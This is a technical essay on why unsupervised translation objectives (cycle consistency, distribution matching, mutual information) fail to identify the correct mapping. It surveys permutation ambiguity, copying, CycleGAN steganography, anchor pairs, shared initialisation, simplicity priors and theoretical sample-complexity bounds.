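Suppose there are $N$ English and $N$ German sentences, all equally frequent within each language. A translator can pair each English sentence with a different German one in $N!$ ways. Every such translator has mutual information $\log N$, the maximum, and matches the German frequencies exactly. Each also recovers every sentence after a round trip, so dual reconstruction reaches its maximum of zero.

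With ten sentences there are 3,628,800 such translators, and only one is completely correct. A translator picked at random gets one sentence right on average, whatever the number of sentences $N$. Identifying the correct pairing takes $\log_2 N!$ bits of information, about 8,529 bits for 1,000 sentences, and these objectives provide none of it.

Choosing a lower level of mutual information doesn't help. If a model matches the German frequencies, swapping two equally frequent German sentences wherever it produces them preserves the match and only reorders the terms in the formula for mutual information. So any band that contains the correct translator also contains many wrong ones with exactly the same mutual information.

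Image translation has the same problem. CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image without paired examples, trains one network for each direction. Two discriminator networks are trained to distinguish translated images from real ones, and a cycle-consistency loss penalises differences between an image and the result of translating it there and back. In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) prove that shuffling the images before translation, and reversing the shuffle on the way back, turns one perfect solution into another if the shuffle preserves the distribution of images. Swapping two equally probable images is one such shuffle. They also prove the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by a shuffle of this kind.

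Networks can learn these shuffles. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, where the natural solution is to leave each digit unchanged. The network tended to permute the digits instead, for example by swapping 2s and 6s.

### Copying the source

A model trained to translate English into German and back can simply copy the English sentence both times, which recovers it perfectly. The marginal likelihood would penalise the first copy because it isn't German, but a reconstruction objective alone doesn't. Copying is a practical example of the case in Xu and colleagues' theorem where every round trip succeeds although the output has the wrong distribution.

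In *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT*, Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues (2023) saw translation models copy their input while training on unpaired image captions. Training alternated between denoising and back-translation. The back-translation loss fell quickly while the share of copied tokens rose above 80%, and BLEU stayed near zero.

Their remedy uses a classifier that learns to recognise a language from the decoder's first output vector. During back-translation, an extra loss pushes that first token towards the right language, and the later tokens tend to follow because each depends on the ones before it. Results without and with this loss were:

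| Training text and direction | BLEU | Share of tokens copied |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, English to German | 0.22, 27.96 | 87%, 12% |
| Captions, English to French | 0.14, 42.74 | 89%, 5% |
| Large corpora, English to German | 20.51, 20.40 | 18%, 19% |
| Large corpora, English to Kazakh | 1.80, 2.03 | 57%, 42% |
| Large corpora, English to Gujarati | 2.12, 3.55 | 68%, 52% |

The copying figures for the large corpora are averages over both directions. The loss worked very well on captions, which are short and similar. For Kazakh and Gujarati, it reduced copying, but the models still could hardly translate. A translation in the right language can also have the wrong meaning. When Liu and colleagues gave the loss too much weight, the model's output for one caption about a man contained "Frau", the German for "woman".

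### Signals hidden in images

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017), a CycleGAN turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. The recovered photographs contained details that the maps didn't seem to show. For example, a pattern of black dots on one white roof came back exactly, even though that part of the map looked solid grey.

The network had stored the missing details in faint variations between neighbouring pixels. Chu and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the maps before turning them back into photographs. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 brought the error close to its maximum, and ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the image did little damage, so most of the information about the photograph was in the faint variations rather than the visible map.

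"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" attributes the hidden signal to a difference in entropy between photographs and maps. Many photographs correspond to the same map, since a map doesn't show roof colours or individual trees, so a map without a hidden signal can't determine the photograph. But the cycle-consistency loss requires the photograph to be recoverable from the map. If the generated maps exactly matched the distribution of real maps, they couldn't contain the signal, because real maps don't, but the discriminator evidently failed to detect it.

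### What an upper bound removes

Hidden signals look like a good argument for limiting mutual information, since they add information that the output shouldn't contain. Suppose the photographs show four road layouts and four roof colours, with all 16 combinations equally frequent. A correct map shows only the layout, so it carries 2 bits. Now set the upper bound at 2 bits:

| Generated map | Mutual information | Allowed? |
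|---|---|---|
| correct layout | 2 bits | yes |
| correct layout, hidden roof colour | 4 bits | no |
| wrong layout, always the same one for each real layout | 2 bits | yes |
| random layout, hidden roof colour | 2 bits | yes |

The bound removes the surplus information, but it doesn't determine which 2 bits remain.

An upper bound on mutual information also doesn't ensure that a translator ignores typos. If "The train is late", "The train is lat" and "The bus is late" are equally frequent, a translator that gives each a different output has 1.585 bits of mutual information between input and output. This falls to 0.918 bits if the translator gives the first two sentences the same translation, but also if it gives the last two the same translation. An upper bound of 0.918 bits rules out three different outputs but doesn't favour the correct pairing over the wrong one. A more direct remedy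 is to add artificial typos to training sentences and require the translations to stay the same.

An upper bound is even less useful against copying. If every English sentence has its own German translation, a perfect translation identifies its source just as precisely as a copy does. A bound low enough to exclude copying would therefore exclude good translation too.

Adding noise to the intermediate output is easier than enforcing a numerical limit, and it would make faint signals useless for reconstruction. The networks might respond with a stronger signal, but a discriminator could detect that more easily. Noise doesn't help against a consistent wrong pairing. If it replaces "ja" with "nein", or the reverse, 10% of the time, mutual information drops from 1 bit to 0.531 bits for both the correct translator and the swapper. Chu and colleagues suggest instead giving the map an extra channel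 for the missing details, so that the network doesn't need to hide them.

### Sentence pairs and labelled groups

The most direct way to select the right pairing is to give the model some known pairs. If all $N!$ pairings are possible, one known pair still leaves $(N-1)!$. Known pairs help real models much more than this count suggests, because what a model learns from one sentence carries over to others. In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, 50,000 German-English pairs with back-translation gave better results than training without pairs on 100 million sentences in each language. For Russian and English, 20,000 pairs were enough.

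A single pair can be sufficient if other assumptions have already removed most of the alternatives. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove this for continuous data. They assume that the true mapping is smooth and invertible, and that for each input coordinate there is a group of output coordinates with only that input in common. They also need a technical condition that excludes degenerate cases. The proof has three steps:

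1. Among the mappings that match the target distribution, take one whose outputs respond to as few inputs as possible. It can differ from the true mapping only by reordering the input coordinates and transforming each one separately.
2. These transformations must also preserve the distributions of the coordinates, which leaves a finite number of possibilities.
3. With probability 1, a randomly chosen pair contradicts all of them except the true mapping.

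The third step works for a reason that a simple example shows. Suppose that heights follow a bell curve around 170 cm. Reflecting them around the average, so that 190 becomes 150, leaves the distribution unchanged. One pair in which 190 stays 190 rules out the reflection. Only a pair at exactly 170 would fail to rule it out, and a random draw has zero probability of producing one.

Training with one pair reduced the error to 0.20 in an experiment on rotating handwritten digits by 90 degrees, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for six methods that only match distributions. Shrestha and colleagues used ten pairs to turn outlines of shoes into rotated photographs, because real images only roughly satisfy the theorem's assumptions and training doesn't find the exact optimum. The theorem also assumes unlimited unpaired data and an error-free pair, and it doesn't cover discrete data such as sentences.

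Labels for groups of examples can replace pairs. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) builds on a proof that a mapping can become identifiable, meaning that the data determine it uniquely, if it has to match several corresponding groups at once. Suppose "yes" and "ja" both make up 70% of the answers on one topic and 30% on another. Let $a$ be the probability of "ja" for "yes", and $b$ its probability for "no". Matching both topics requires

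$$0.7a + 0.3b = 0.7, \qquad 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.3$$

The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the correct translator. A model that ignores its input fails because it produces "ja" equally often for both topics. This works only if the translator doesn't see the topic label and the topics have the same frequencies in both languages.

### A shared starting point

Most systems that train without pairs begin from a model that already represents both languages in similar ways. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* shows how much this can matter in a small experiment where one "language" was lower-case letters and the other was the same letters in upper case. Copying a letter and converting its case both give perfect reconstruction. When the two forms of each letter started with the same embedding, all ten runs learned to convert the case. With separate embeddings, only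 two of ten did. Reconstruction loss reached zero in every run, so it couldn't be used to tell which solution a run had found.

The result was similar for real languages. With an initial model trained on only 10,000 sentences, no amount of further unpaired text produced a usable translator. With one trained on 20 million, further training on 100,000 sentences was enough to reach about 20 BLEU. This fits the earlier calculation, in which idealised back-translation preserves whatever association it starts with.

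Even from a good starting point, a system can still confuse words that occur in similar contexts. One system translated "Vier Karten" ("four maps") in a headline as "Eight things". It had learned that "Vier" was a number but not which one, and back-translation does not correct a system that consistently swaps two numbers. The corpora also need to match. For German to English, the BLEU score fell from 23.3 to 11.5 when the German text came from politics instead of news.

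More languages may provide further clues. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Aharon, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) trains several models for one language pair, each with a different additional language. It then trains every model on their averaged translations. This raised chrF, a measure of overlap in short character sequences, by an average of 1.7 points for translation from English and 0.67 for translation into English. Averaging can remove mistakes that differ between the models, but not ones they share.

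Similarities between sentences can also identify the pairing. Suppose three points lie at distances 3, 4 and 5 from each other, and so do their counterparts in another space. Only one of the six possible pairings preserves all three distances. If the distances were all equal, every pairing would preserve them, so they couldn't identify the right one. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) matches images with text by searching for the pairing that best preserves the distances.

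In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to translating one language model's text vectors into another's without paired examples. In one test, the translated vector was closest to the correct counterpart, out of 8,192 candidates, 91% of the time. Removing only the loss that preserves similarities reduced accuracy to 0%, as did removing only the cycle-consistency loss or one of the discriminators. Training was unstable, and they kept the best of several runs. The method depends on the two models arranging texts in similar ways, which seems to hold less well for CLIP, a model trained on images and text, where accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

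### Preferring simple mappings

Translation follows rules, so it is simpler to describe than an arbitrary pairing of sentences, which needs a long list of exceptions. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (*The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, 2017) propose that methods such as CycleGAN succeed because their networks are just large enough to match the target distribution. The simplest mapping that matches it is then usually the one people want.

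Their smallest example has two parallel line segments of equal length. Infinitely many mappings from one segment to the other keep the points evenly spread. A network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two of these mappings, one that keeps the order of the points and one that reverses it.

They also prove a more general bound, measuring complexity by the number of layers. There are at most as many substantially different simplest mappings as there are ways for a network up to twice as deep to map either domain to itself while preserving its distribution. The proof assumes that a network's function essentially determines its weights, which nobody had proved for deep networks of this type. It also doesn't show that such self-mappings are rare. Galanti and colleagues searched for one and found none, but the digit permutations that Moriakov and colleagues found are close to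 being such mappings.

Their experiments suggest that extra capacity can weaken the connection between input and output. When they converted photographs of men into women, a six-layer network gave a similarity of 0.27 between the original and converted faces. An eight-layer network gave more realistic results, but the similarity fell to 0.10. To get both realism and similarity, they first trained a small network and then required a larger one to stay close to it.

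Preferring simple mappings can't resolve every ambiguity. Reversing a line segment is as simple as preserving its order, and swapping the translations of "four" and "eight" takes no more rules than translating them correctly.

### Theory of translation without pairs

Restricting how a translator works can remove most of the wrong pairings. If it must replace each word separately and has a vocabulary of 100 words, $\log_2 100!$, or 525, bits are enough to specify it, compared with 8,529 bits for an arbitrary pairing of 1,000 sentences. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (2026) relies on such a restriction to match recorded syllables with written ones. It cites a proof that the mapping is identifiable if the syllable boundaries are known, the language meets mild conditions, and the distributions of speech and text match exactly, though in real data they match only approximately.

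Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask how much data unsupervised translation would need when the two languages don't cover the same subjects. They assume that the correct translator belongs to a known set of one-to-one translators. A prior, such as a language model, scores how plausible each output is, and the method picks the translator with the most plausible outputs. The one-to-one assumption excludes translators that ignore their input. Without it, the method would pick one that always produces the most probable sentence.

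Plausibility helps because a wrong word eventually leads to an unlikely statement. If a translator always turns "reef" into "ocean basin", the first sentence may sound fine, but a later one will describe sea turtles in the basin. GPT-3 gave a passage with this mistake about a thousandth of the probability of the correct version.

In one of their two models of language, a random share $\alpha$ of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages. A translator that gets $k$ texts wrong avoids producing nonsense with probability of roughly $(1-\alpha)^k$. To rule out every bad translator in $\Theta$, $k$ must therefore be around $\ln|\Theta|/\alpha$. The theorem makes this precise. With $m$ observed texts from a language of $|T|$ texts, the error rate is, with high probability, at most a constant times

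$$\frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha \min(m, |T|)}$$

A nearly matching lower bound shows that, for some sets of translators, no method can do much better.

If $\Theta$ contains every possible pairing, $\ln|\Theta|$ is about $|T|\ln|T|$ and the bound guarantees nothing. But suppose that 100 yes-or-no choices specify the translator, a tenth of texts are nonsense and the language has 10 million texts. With the constants from the proof, observing 625,000 texts then guarantees an error rate of at most 0.73%, with 99% probability. The earlier capacity estimate for Xu and colleagues' Turkish-English model was 334 million bits. If a translator takes that many bits to specify, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% would require a language with about 22 trillion texts. Such a model may still translate well, but this theorem wouldn't explain why.

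Their second model consists of facts such as "sharks eat salmon", and the translator has to translate each animal's name consistently. If one Welsh sentence contains "siarc" twice, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", then "siarc" probably means "shark". The other words in sentences with "siarc" then become easier to identify. For $r$ animals in the source language, $n$ in the target language and an average of $d$ facts per animal, the error rate is at most of the order of

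$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\ln n}{\alpha d} + \sqrt{\frac{r \ln n}{m}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ now measures how far the facts in the two languages agree. More text reduces only the second term. The first falls when the languages express more facts about each animal or agree on more of them, so a richer language is easier to translate.

Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed both results in simulations, but they used artificial languages, and their theorems don't cover how long it would take to find the best translator. They also point out that a plausible translation isn't necessarily correct, since two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.
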